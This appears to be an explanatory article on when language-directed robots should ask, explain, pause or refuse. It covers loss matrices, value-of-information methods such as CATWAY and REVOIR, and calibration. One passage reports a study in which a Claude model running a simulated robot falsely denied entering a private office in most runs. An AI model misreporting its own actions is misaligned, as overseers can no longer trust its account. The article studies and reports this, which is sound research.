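# When a robot should stop to ask, or to explain itself, before it continues a task

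## What it means for a robot to stop and ask, or to stop and explain

Some robots now take instructions in ordinary language and work out the steps themselves. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's robots can carry out sequences that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. During such a sequence, the robot may not know some detail of what its user wants, or a person nearby may want to know why it is doing something. In either case, someone has to speak, and the robot has to either continue or wait in the meantime.

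Suppose a robot is clearing a kitchen, and its owner has told it to "throw out the old bottles." The robot has put two bottles in a bag and is reaching for a third, a dusty bottle of olive oil, when the owner asks, "Why are you taking that one?"

The robot never checked whether "old" meant empty, past its date, or just dusty. The owner's question is also unclear, since the owner might be curious or might be politely telling the robot to put the bottle down.

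### Four kinds of exchange

A **clarification question** is a question the robot asks a person because it lacks information about what that person wants, such as "By old, do you mean the empty ones?" In a simple case from Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?*, a robot told to pick up a bowl needs to ask which one if there are five on the table, but not if there is only one.

A reply to such a question may not settle it. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a paper on ambiguous inputs to AI models, sets out requirements that also apply well to robots. A clarification must determine a single answer (formally, one answer has probability 1 given the clarified input) and preserve the meaning of the original. The paper's example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which has more than one adaptation. Specifying the 1967 animated film resolves the ambiguity.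 Asking who voiced Mowgli in that film is just as precise, but it changes the question. In the kitchen, "the empty ones" meets both requirements if the robot can see which bottles are empty. "Leave the bottles and do the jars" is clear but fails the second requirement because it replaces the original instruction.

A robot is more likely to get a usable reply if it offers options. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a household system that adds a short list of possible interpretations to its question. The list includes only interpretations that fit the robot's skills, recorded locations and current surroundings, so the owner should not choose something the robot cannot do.

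In a **request for explanation**, a person asks the robot why it did, is doing or will do something. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would want to ask household robots after watching videos or reading reports of their work. Of the why-questions, 28% named an alternative, such as why the robot picked an orange and not another fruit. Earlier research on explanation suggests that people expect a comparison even when they don't name an alternative. If the owner asks why the robot took the bottle, "Its date passed in March, and the one beside it is good until next year" would therefore be a better reply than "Because it is old", since it also explains why the robot left the other bottle.

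The robot's reply must also describe its decision accurately. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to the robot's logs may make up a plausible reason. Even a model with access to the facts may give a false account. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models control a simulated robot. One of them, Fable 5.1, denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs despite knowing or suspecting that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in everyday use.

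In an **approval request**, the robot states an action it has already chosen and asks permission to carry it out: "I am about to throw away this olive oil. Is that all right?" A clarification question can be worded almost the same way, but the robot asks it before settling on an action. This difference affects how useful the answer is. If a distracted owner says yes, the robot throws the oil away without changing its interpretation of "old". If the owner says no, the oil is saved, but the robot still doesn't know whether it misinterpreted "old" or the owner objected only to throwing away this particular bottle.

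A **stop command** is an order to cease acting. The robot should end its motion and doesn't need to reply. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that direct humanoid robots, recommends that fixed code, rather than the model, enforce hard limits that have unambiguous triggers. Few triggers are less ambiguous than the word "stop", so this advice seems to apply to it too.

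| Exchange | Who speaks first | Who lacks information | What counts as a satisfactory reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification question | Robot | Robot, about what the person wants | One that leaves a single reading of the original instruction |
| Request for explanation | Person | Person, about the robot's reasons | A true reason that accounts for this action over the alternatives |
| Approval request | Robot | Person, about what is coming; the robot lacks only permission | Yes or no, from someone entitled to decide |
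| Stop command | Person | Possibly nobody | No words; the robot ceases to act |

The grammatical form of an utterance doesn't reliably show which kind of exchange is taking place. Wachowiak and colleagues began with 2,037 questions and discarded 144, most of them commands in the form of a question, such as "Could you clean the fridge?" The owner's "Why are you taking that one?" could likewise be a command to stop, and whether the robot should halt when it hears such a question is a separate problem. The exchanges can also affect one another. One participant wanted to ask, "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" This is a request for explanation, prompted by the robot's failure to ask a clarification question (or at least request approval).

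### Pausing, giving up and waiting safely

A robot **pauses** when it stops a task in a way that lets it resume later. To resume, it has to keep track of what it has done, what it is holding and what comes next. A robot can pause without talking to anyone. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that Google DeepMind's planning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work by itself once the area is clear.

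If the robot abandons the task, it drops the goal as well as the motion, and half the bottles stay on the counter until somebody gives a new instruction. A paused robot looks the same to the owner at first, because it is also standing still in the kitchen. A robot that stops should therefore report whether it has paused or abandoned the task.

A **safe stopping point** is a state in which the robot can wait without creating a new danger. A robot that freezes while holding a glass bottle over a tiled floor has stopped moving, but it hasn't reached a safe stopping point because it could still drop the bottle. It can reach one by setting the bottle on the counter. A two-legged robot in mid-step has no safe stopping point until it is balanced.

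Whether a stop is safe also depends on who or what could be harmed. Parada describes the DeepMind model bringing a robot to "a safe stop" when someone comes too close, which collaborative safety standards require. This protects the person approaching, but it may leave the robot holding a bottle in the air.

### From an instruction to a moving arm

*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) describes a common three-layer design for humanoid robots. The top layer, a vision-language model, takes in images and text, interprets the instruction and decides on the steps. The middle layer, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a short instruction such as "pick up the green bottle" into movement commands. The bottom layer, a controller, converts those commands into coordinated motion of the joints.

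Google DeepMind divides the work in much the same way. Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks with people, plans and tracks progress, and it leaves movement to a separate action model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest action model in November.

Some systems leave out the middle layer. In HomeBody, OpenAI's GPT Astra chooses directly from a library of ready-made skills for navigating, picking, placing and opening a drawer. Huh and colleagues ran it on a real humanoid in a kitchen new to the system. One instruction was to throw away the milk and orange juice cartons that had gone bad, which is nearly the same as the bottle example. Whichever design they use, these robots check the results of their actions as they work. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a robot that pulls on a drawer, then takes a new image to decide whether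 to reach inside or pull again.

For the bottles, the planner takes the instruction and a view of the room and produces a plan such as "go to the counter, pick up a bottle, drop it in the bag, repeat". The most natural time to ask a question is before the planner makes this plan, while the meaning of "old" is still open. The next chance is between steps, just before the planner calls a skill. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proposes a checkpoint that decides before every skill call whether the robot should execute, ask or refuse. The robot can also ask when a new instruction arrives during the task. If the owner calls out "and take the boxes too", *CIRRA* has the robot check that the new words correspond to one skill and a definite location before it adds them to the plan.

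The lower layers are a worse place to ask a question, because the planner has already chosen the bottle by the time the gripper closes. But a robot may be able to ask while it keeps working. Hansen and Xu describe a model that works out what comes next while the robot is still performing the current action, to avoid "stop-and-think" pauses. A robot built this way could ask about the third bottle while still bagging the second.

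### Why an instruction may not be ready to carry out

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) define abstention as withholding execution. They built a benchmark called RoboAbstention from 1,250 images of real scenes and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, and they sort the problems with these instructions into eight categories. They assume a robot with a camera and a gripper, no other senses, and no memory of earlier conversation. Even the best model they tested went ahead with most of the instructions.

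| Category | Example | Can a question resolve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | Sometimes: the person may know where it is |
| Ambiguous referent | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table", with several blocks | Yes |
| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there", with no pointing or earlier talk | Yes |
| Subjective intent | "Hand me my favorite drink" | Yes |
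| Physical infeasibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | No |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | No, though the person may be able to smell it |
| Contradictory instructions | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | No, unless the person drops a requirement |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", when it is already off | Usually a report is enough |

The last column is an interpretation of the definitions, which the benchmark does not measure. A language model judge labeled each response either "act" or "abstain", so a good question and a flat refusal earn the same credit. Derner notes the same limitation in a recent benchmark of this kind and treats the two responses separately, with a question for ambiguous instructions and a refusal for infeasible ones.

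Questions work best when an instruction has several workable readings and the person can pick one. *PARAssist* (2026) lists three kinds of ambiguity that service robots meet: which object, which place and what type of help. "Throw out the old bottles" has the first two, because it doesn't specify which bottles or whether they go in the trash or the recycling.

If a robot is told to put a keyboard in a cup, no answer to a question will make the keyboard fit, so the robot should report the problem. The person may then say to put the keyboard beside the cup. *What Is a Clarification?* would count that as a new instruction, because it changes the original request. The case is less clear when the robot lacks an ability, because a person can sometimes help. If "old" turns out to mean that the milk smells sour, a robot with only a camera and a gripper can't check this itself, but it can hold out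 the bottle, ask the owner to smell it, and then finish the job.

The eight categories cover only benign instructions. Derner adds a condition for unsafe ones, which break a safety rule or come from someone not entitled to give them, and says the robot should refuse them. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) propose a broader test. Before accepting an order, a robot should establish whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it right now, whether its role obliges it to, and whether doing it would violate any norm. If a visiting child tells the robot to pour the wine down the sink, the instruction is unambiguous, but the robot should still not obey. Briggs and colleagues also cite experiments, which they call preliminary evidence, suggesting that a robot that asks for clarification when it should refuse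 outright can have a bad influence on both the speaker and bystanders.

### An early case: "Runaround"

Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround" introduced his Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to hurt people or to stand by while they get hurt. The Second requires it to follow human orders unless that would break the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the other two. In the story, two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a deposit surrounded by danger. The order is casual, and Speedy's makers have strengthened its Third Law because the robot was expensive. Obedience and self-protection therefore balance out, and Speedy keeps circling the deposit.

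Briggs and colleagues argue that poor communication between the robot and its crew causes the trouble in Isaac Asimov's "Runaround," though readers usually take the story as a puzzle about how to rank the laws of robotics. Donovan never told the robot, Speedy, that its errand to fetch selenium was urgent, and once Speedy was stuck it could only recite Gilbert and Sullivan. In the version Briggs and colleagues rewrote, Speedy radios back that caustic vapors could damage it. Donovan replies that the crew may die without the selenium, and the robot goes ahead.

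The ranking matters somewhat, since a Third Law of ordinary strength would presumably have sent Speedy into the vapors. But that robot would have gone in as readily for a routine errand as for a rescue, because only the engineers knew which one this was. In a second rewrite, Briggs and colleagues have Speedy object before it sets out. Donovan asks why, learns that the charts show volcanic activity in the sector where he was sending it, and sends it to a different one.

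## Weighing a question against acting or refusing

A robot that is unsure about an instruction can make a mistake by acting or by asking. If it throws out the olive oil when the owner meant only the empty bottles, the owner loses the oil. If it asks about every bottle, it saves the owner little or no effort. Decision theory compares such mistakes by assigning each a number for how bad it would be and multiplying that number by the probability of the mistake. The sum of these products for a response is its expected loss, and the robot should choose the response with the lowest expected loss.

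### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz weighed asking against acting or doing nothing for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user about it, or do nothing.

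Horvitz measures outcomes in utilities, which rate how good each outcome is for the user on a scale from 0 to 1, so the program selects the option with the highest expected utility rather than the lowest expected loss. The numbers here are invented but follow the pattern he describes.

| Response | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
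| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth 0.2 + 0.8p, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.1p, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 3/7 (43%), and acting is best when p is above 5/7 (71%). Between these thresholds, the program is too uncertain to do either and should ask. A question is never the ideal response in this table, but it is worth at least 0.7 whether or not the user wants an appointment.

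The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted appointment window will annoy a user more if they are concentrating on something else. If the value of that outcome drops from 0.2 to 0, the threshold for acting rises from 71% to 78%, although the program's information about the user's wishes is unchanged. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold between doing nothing and acting.

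### A loss matrix that includes refusal

A robot needs to be able to refuse an instruction as well as ask about it, because it can do serious harm, whereas the worst LookOut could do was put an unwanted window on the screen. Derner's checkpoint, CATWAY, compares executing, asking and refusing using a **loss matrix**, which rates how bad each response would be for each of four kinds of instruction.

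| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ratios between the penalties matter, so doubling every penalty would change no decision. A needless question about a clear instruction has a penalty of 1, and carrying out an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 20.

To get a threshold from the matrix, let p be the probability that the instruction is clear rather than ambiguous. Executing has a penalty of 0 if the instruction is clear and 5 if it is ambiguous, so its expected penalty is 5(1 − p). Asking has a penalty of 1 if the instruction is clear and 0 if it is ambiguous, so its expected penalty is p. Executing has the lower expected penalty when 5(1 − p) < p, or p > 5/6 (about 83%).

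If an instruction has an 80% chance of being clear and a 20% chance of being ambiguous, executing it has an expected loss of 1.0 and asking has an expected loss of 0.8, so the robot should ask. If the chance of it being clear rises to 90%, the expected loss is 0.5 for executing and 0.9 for asking, so the robot should go ahead. Refusing has an expected loss of 3.8 at 80% and 3.9 at 90%. It is never the best response when the instruction must be either clear or ambiguous, because asking has a lower loss in both cases.

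A robot needs to be much more confident to act without asking if the instruction might be unsafe. If p is the probability that the instruction is safe, the expected penalty is 20(1 − p) for executing, p + 2(1 − p) for asking and 4p for refusing. Executing is better than asking only when p is above 18/19, or about 95%, and refusing is better than asking only when p is below 2/5. A robot that is 50% sure an instruction is safe should ask, because the expected penalty is 1.5 for asking, 2 for refusing and 10 for executing.

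If the doubt is about feasibility, the robot should execute the task when the probability that it is feasible is above 2/3 and refuse when that probability is below 1/4. It can act on less confidence here because the penalty for trying something impossible is only 3.

A robot may have all of these doubts at once. Derner shows that it should execute when the probability of "clear" is greater than the sum of 5 times the probability of "ambiguous", 2 times that of "infeasible" and 18 times that of "unsafe". For example, if an instruction is 90% likely to be clear, 6% ambiguous, 2% infeasible and 2% unsafe, the weighted sum is 0.70, which is less than 0.90, so the robot acts. If 2 percentage points move from "ambiguous" to "unsafe", the sum rises to 0.96 and the robot asks. A threshold on the probability of "clear" alone would not distinguish the two cases, because it is 90% in both.

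### Who should set the numbers

Changing one penalty can change what the robot does. If the penalty for a needless question is 2 instead of 1, because the owner is on the phone, the robot needs to be only 5/7 sure that an instruction is clear before it acts, down from 5/6. When it is 80% sure, asking now has an expected penalty of 1.6 and executing still has one of 1.0, so the robot goes ahead instead of asking. If the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction is 100 instead of 20, the robot must be 98/99 sure that the instruction is safe before it acts. The threshold for refusing doesn't change, so the robot asks more often without refusing more often.

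Derner leaves the matrix to the operator, but he chose the test values himself without consulting operators of real robots. LookOut came with default utilities that users could change, or they could set the two thresholds directly, which is probably easier for most people. Each threshold still implies a judgment about how bad each mistake would be. An owner who tells a robot to act only when it is 95% sure is treating a wrong action as 19 times as bad as a needless question.

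Needless questions and lost olive oil mostly affect the owner, but an unsafe action may harm a guest or a child. It would therefore make sense to let the owner adjust the penalty for asking a question, but not the penalty for an unsafe action. Owners may also dislike refusals more than a safety engineer would. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses. If the penalty for refusing a clear instruction is 8 instead of 4, a robot with doubts about safety should refuse only when the probability of "clear" is below 2/9, compared with 2/5 before.

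A single matrix also assigns the same penalties to every ambiguous instruction. Putting a spoon in the wrong drawer has a penalty of 5, and so does throwing out a bottle the owner wanted to keep. With one average figure, the robot will ask too often about spoons and not often enough about bottles. Separate penalties for separate actions would fix this, but somebody would have to set many more numbers.

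### How CATWAY did in tests

CATWAY turns a language model's answers into probabilities for the four kinds of instruction, then applies the matrix. Derner fitted the conversion on 432 household instructions and left it unchanged for the tests. He used three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step, for six configurations in total.

The test sets were 441 further household instructions, 181 instructions for a factory arm and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation benchmark by other researchers. Derner compared CATWAY with a plain prompt to choose a response, a prompt that also includes the loss matrix, and an agent that writes a plan with no separate check. The table gives the average loss per instruction, so lower is better.

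| Method | Household | Factory arm and delivery robot | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Prompt stating the costs | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Plain prompt | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Agent with no check | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

On household instructions, CATWAY had a significantly lower cost in all 18 comparisons (three alternatives in six configurations). Its cost was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons for the two new robots and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV, but it was never significantly higher.

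The prompt that includes the loss matrix came closest to CATWAY. On each test set other than the household one, CATWAY did significantly better than this prompt in only two of six configurations. CATWAY also needs eleven model responses per decision, while the prompt needs one. For some models, then, putting the matrix in the prompt may work nearly as well with much less computation. Two other decision rules that Derner fitted to the same household data also did about as well as CATWAY in the new settings, so the loss matrix doesn't fully explain the results there.

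The tests on the household set and the two new robots included 142 unsafe instructions, and CATWAY executed none of them in any configuration. It refused 849 times out of 852 and asked the other three times. Derner also tested a scripted reply in which the person confirmed the instruction and told the robot to go ahead, and CATWAY still executed nothing unsafe. With the prompt that states the costs, unsafe instructions were executed five times out of 852, a difference that could be due to chance.

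Because of this caution, CATWAY carried out 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt. An owner would notice the difference, even if each needless question is only a small loss in the matrix.

The comparison also favors CATWAY somewhat, because Derner scored every method with the same matrix that CATWAY minimizes. He repeated the scoring with ten other matrices, and CATWAY kept its lead over the three alternatives on the household set and with the two new robots. A more serious limitation is that all the decisions were about text. No robot moved, even in simulation, and the people answering its questions followed a script. The results show that the rule picks sensible responses to written instructions, but not how well it would work with a camera, in a noisy kitchen, or with an owner who gives an incomplete answer.

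### What an answer is worth

The matrix assigns a fixed penalty to asking, but a question's usefulness depends entirely on what the robot does after the reply. According to Derner, asking is best when the penalty for the question plus the expected penalty for the decision after the reply is lower than the expected penalty for the best immediate response.

If the robot always decided correctly after the reply, every question would carry a penalty of 1, whatever the instruction. CATWAY's matrix instead sets no penalty for a question about an ambiguous instruction, because the question was needed. A penalty of 1 there would lower the threshold for acting from 5/6 to 4/5. The matrix also raises the penalty to 2 for a question about an unsafe instruction. That equals the 1 for asking plus a 1-in-20 chance of a penalty of 20, incurred if the person insists and the robot gives in.

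The **value of information** is how much an answer is expected to improve the robot's next decision. To calculate it, the robot finds the best action for each possible answer and averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the value of the best action it could take now. If the difference outweighs the burden of asking, the robot should ask.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that "old" means empty, a 45% chance that it means past its date, and a 45% chance that it means dusty. The olive oil is dusty and past its date, but there is still oil in the bottle. The penalty is 5 for wrongly throwing it out and 2 for wrongly leaving it. The expected penalty is 0.5 for throwing it out and 1.8 for leaving it, so if the robot doesn't ask, it should throw the bottle out.

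If the robot asks, "Do you mean the empty ones?", it will know from the answer what to do with this bottle. The expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0, so the question is worth 0.5. The robot should ask if the loss from interrupting is 0.3 and carry on without asking if it is 1.

The robot could instead ask, "Do you mean the dusty ones?" If the owner says yes, the bottle goes. If the owner says no, the bottle still goes, because "past its date" is still far more likely than "empty". Neither answer changes the decision about the olive oil, so the question has no value for this bottle.

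Yet the question about dust reduces the robot's uncertainty more. Researchers measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The question about dust removes about 0.99 bits, because the robot considers yes and no almost equally likely. The question about empty bottles removes only 0.47. A robot that chose its questions to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible would therefore pick the useless one. (For a dusty bottle that is still in date, the question about dust would be worth asking.)

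### REVOIR: simulating the answer before asking

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that makes this calculation with a language model. In their tests on ambiguous questions, it works as follows:

1. The model writes five guesses about what the user might want and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. REVOIR converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
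2. The model proposes an action, and REVOIR rates how well it would serve the user under each guess. The weighted average, minus any cost to the user, is the value of acting now.
3. The model proposes five questions. For each one, it simulates the user's answer under every guess, revises the weights, chooses a new action and rates that action.
4. REVOIR averages those ratings and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer. This gives the value of asking.
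5. If the best question has a higher value than acting now, REVOIR asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

The user sets the penalty for long messages by stating how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within the limit carry no penalty, and the penalty rises to 1 at twice the limit.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove the standard result that an answer can't make the robot's decision worse in expectation. After hearing the answer, the robot can still do what it had planned, or it can switch to something better. If it would do the same thing whatever the answer, the answer's value is zero. The proof assumes that the robot interprets answers correctly and that asking changes nothing except what the robot knows.

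REIGN is the same system as REVOIR except that it values a question by how much uncertainty it removes. Both systems were tested with a small Llama model on CondAmbigQA, a set of questions with several valid readings. REVOIR's best average score for correctness was 0.55 out of 1, when it asked 5.6 questions per conversation. REIGN asked as many as nine and stayed below 0.54. It kept asking because each reply reduced its uncertainty about the user, even when its final answer didn't improve.

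Having the language model reason more didn't solve the problem either. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini decide whether to ask, it asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer based on the interpretation it had already chosen.

#### Acting first and accepting a correction

Most work on clarification assumes that the conversation ends when the system acts. But in a kitchen, the owner can still say "No, not that one" after the robot acts, and this reaction shows whether the robot understood. REVOIR therefore adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting.

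In the bottle example, suppose the robot puts the olive oil in an open bag while the owner is watching. If that was wrong, the owner objects and the robot takes the bottle out again, for a penalty of 1 instead of 5. The chance of this is 10%, so acting has an expected penalty of 0.1. Asking first has a penalty of 0.3 every time, so the robot should bag the bottle and let the owner correct it.

REVOIR behaved this way on CondAmbigQA. When users could correct a wrong answer, it needed two to four questions and corrections in total, and its answers were about as good as before. Every other method used more questions and corrections than it had when the conversation ended with its answer. At its best, REIGN scored slightly higher than REVOIR (0.58 against 0.57), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

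Robots will have fewer chances than chatbots to guess and correct their mistakes afterward. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, point out that guessing can be more efficient than asking on an automated phone line, whereas repairing a wrong physical action is likely to be much more trouble than asking a question. The owner can take a bottle back out of an open bag, but can't recover oil that the robot has poured down the sink. Somebody also has to be watching to correct the robot.

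#### Household planning

The test closest to a robot's work was ADAPT, a text simulation of a home with more than 230 objects. The system carries out cooking tasks, such as making an omelet for breakfast, for a simulated user with unstated preferences. One user might want non-dairy milk, and another might want drinks served first. The score is the share of the user's preferences that the result satisfies.

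With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56.0% for new ones. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions in this setting satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% and 49.5%, respectively, nearly matching a system that always asks while using one-eleventh as many questions.

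With examples, REVOIR also scored about six points higher than the system that always asks. Since that system had more answers to work with, part of the gain must come from how REVOIR uses what it learns, not only from when it asks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found, for instance, that tracking each preference separately helped substantially.

REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. It looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. According to the paper, it isn't yet designed to mix questions freely with physical steps. A robot clearing a counter has to mix them, and an answer becomes less useful as the work proceeds.

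### The same calculation with a flat price per question

Dong, Hu and colleagues published a simpler version some months earlier in *Value of Information* (2026). Their agent asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, which makes the possible answers easy to list, and every question carries the same penalty. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping.

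They mainly compared their method with a common alternative, in which the agent keeps asking until its confidence passes a fixed threshold. They report that their method matched or beat the best-tuned version of that alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without anyone having to find a new threshold for each task. A correct diagnosis was worth 10 points and a correctly guessed animal only 1, with the same penalty for each question. In a diagnosis example, their agent kept asking for several rounds after the fixed-threshold agent had stopped, because a wrong diagnosis would lose it more points. CATWAY's single matrix can't adjust to the stakes in this way unless somebody changes its entries.

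The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. In one series of tests combining animal guessing and diagnosis, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points with a penalty of 0.05 per question, but lost by 0.90 with a penalty of 0.10. With a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities shouldn't expect to lose by asking, since it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, so the language model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were less reliable for diagnosis than for animals.

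They also acknowledge that a fixed penalty for each question is a simplification. Most owners would find a tenth question more annoying than the first.

### When asking does harm

Dong and colleagues' agent and REVOIR can only ask or act, not refuse, and both treat the user's time as the only drawback of asking. Jackson and Williams have shown that a question can also mislead people about what a robot is willing to do. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch a student, and the robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" Even if the robot has a rule against punching anyone, its question suggests that it is willing to punch one of them. People normally ask for details only if the details affect what they will do next, so listeners assume the same of a robot. If the robot then refuses to punch Alice, it is still unclear whether it would punch Bob.

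In the 2019 experiment, Jackson and Williams showed online participants a video in which a humanoid robot, Pepper, says that a colleague's experiment is running on one of the computers in a laboratory. Participants rated whether it would be permissible for the robot to knock over a computer, and whether the robot would think so. They then watched a person tell the robot either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over. In both versions, the robot asked whether the person meant the one on the left or the right. Participants answered the same questions again afterward. The results supported the researchers' predictions that asking which computer to knock over would misrepresent what the robot was willing to do and weaken participants' own objection to the act.

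*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) proposes that a robot simulate every reading of a command before asking about it, and discard those that are forbidden or impossible. If several readings remain, the robot asks about only those. If one remains, it says it assumes the person meant that one and begins. If none remain, it refuses and explains why. Suppose a robot may move a plastic vase but not a fragile one, and someone says "Get the vase." The robot says it will get the plastic one and explains why it can't get the other.

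In a test of the refusal, 80 people each watched one of two videos. In both, an office worker alone in the building tells the robot to steal "the cash box". In one video the robot asks whether the worker means the green box or the red one. In the other it says it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. Participants who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible and were much more likely to think the robot would object to it.

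The evidence was far stronger for an effect on what participants thought the robot would consider permissible than for an effect on what they considered permissible themselves. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a predicted difference than no difference, were about 12,900 and about 19, respectively. The video with the question ended before the robot could refuse, and a refusal might have repaired some of the damage. Both experiments used staged videos and asked for opinions immediately afterward, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or changes what anyone does.

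A loss matrix can account for this harm in its entry for asking about an unsafe instruction. Derner's value of 2 for that entry covers only the risk that the person insists and the robot gives in. An operator who also worried that asking implies willingness could raise the value to 5. The robot would then refuse once the chance that the instruction is unsafe passed 3/8, instead of 3/5.

But raising that entry also makes the robot more willing to act without asking. Asking now has a higher cost relative to executing, so the threshold for acting falls from 18/19 to 15/16. If an instruction has a 94% chance of being clear and a 6% chance of being unsafe, a robot that would have asked now goes ahead. To prevent this, the operator has to raise the cost of executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to at least 23.

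The matrix also doesn't determine what the robot says. CATWAY decides whether to ask, and in Derner's tests the question was always a general request to clarify the instruction. With a command like "Get the vase", which has one acceptable reading and one forbidden one, the wording of the question determines whether the robot seems willing to do the forbidden thing. Jackson and Williams' method handles this well when a command has only a few readings, but "Take the thing to the place" could have hundreds, too many to simulate or to list in a question.

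Refusing can have drawbacks too, although the matrix gives it a penalty of 0 when the instruction is unsafe. Jackson and Williams cite earlier work in which people liked a robot less when the bluntness of its refusal didn't match the seriousness of the request. A robot that lectures its owner over a minor rule may be right to refuse and still make the owner less willing to use it.

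## How a robot can detect that it does not know enough

The decision rules above depend on probabilities that the robot has to estimate. For example, a robot that should act only when an instruction is at least 5/6 likely to be clear must first estimate how likely that is. In most of the systems described here, the estimate comes from the language model that does the planning.

### Getting a probability from a language model

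A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If a robot has its model label the instruction "throw out the old bottles" as A (clear) or B (ambiguous), the **token probabilities** of "A" and "B" can serve as the model's confidence. This method needs only one response from the model, but many companies don't give users access to these probabilities. Only one of the six model configurations in Derner's tests of CATWAY returned usable token probabilities.

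The robot can ask a language model the same question several times. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the answers can differ. If seven answers out of ten are "clear", the robot can take 70% as its estimate of the probability that "clear" is correct. This works with almost any model, but it takes ten responses instead of one.

The robot can also ask the model to state a probability in words, such as "80% clear". This takes one response and no special access, but the model generates the figure like any other text, so it may not match how often the model is right. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) compares ways of deciding when a robot should check which object a person means. In simulated exchanges, relying on the model's stated confidence gave worse results than two methods based on conformal prediction (explained below), at every limit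 on the number of questions.

### Calibration

**Calibration** is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a robot labels 20 instructions "clear", each with 90% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 18 of them are clear. If only 14 are, the robot is overconfident, because it was right 70% of the time.

With CATWAY's loss matrix, this error changes what the robot should do. At 90% confidence, it acts on all 20 instructions. If six of them are ambiguous, each adds a penalty of 5, for a total loss of 30. Asking about all 20 would have had a total loss of 14, a penalty of 1 for each needless question about a clear instruction.

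One common correction, temperature scaling, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. The robot still favors the same interpretation but now asks before acting. The designer chooses T by comparing the model's confidence with the right answers on a set of labeled instructions.

Calibration alone isn't enough. If 60% of an owner's instructions are clear, a robot that gives every instruction a 60% chance of being clear is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which ones are clear.

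### KnowNo and conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that doesn't need a well-calibrated model. Much of the later work on when robots should ask builds on KnowNo or uses it for comparison.

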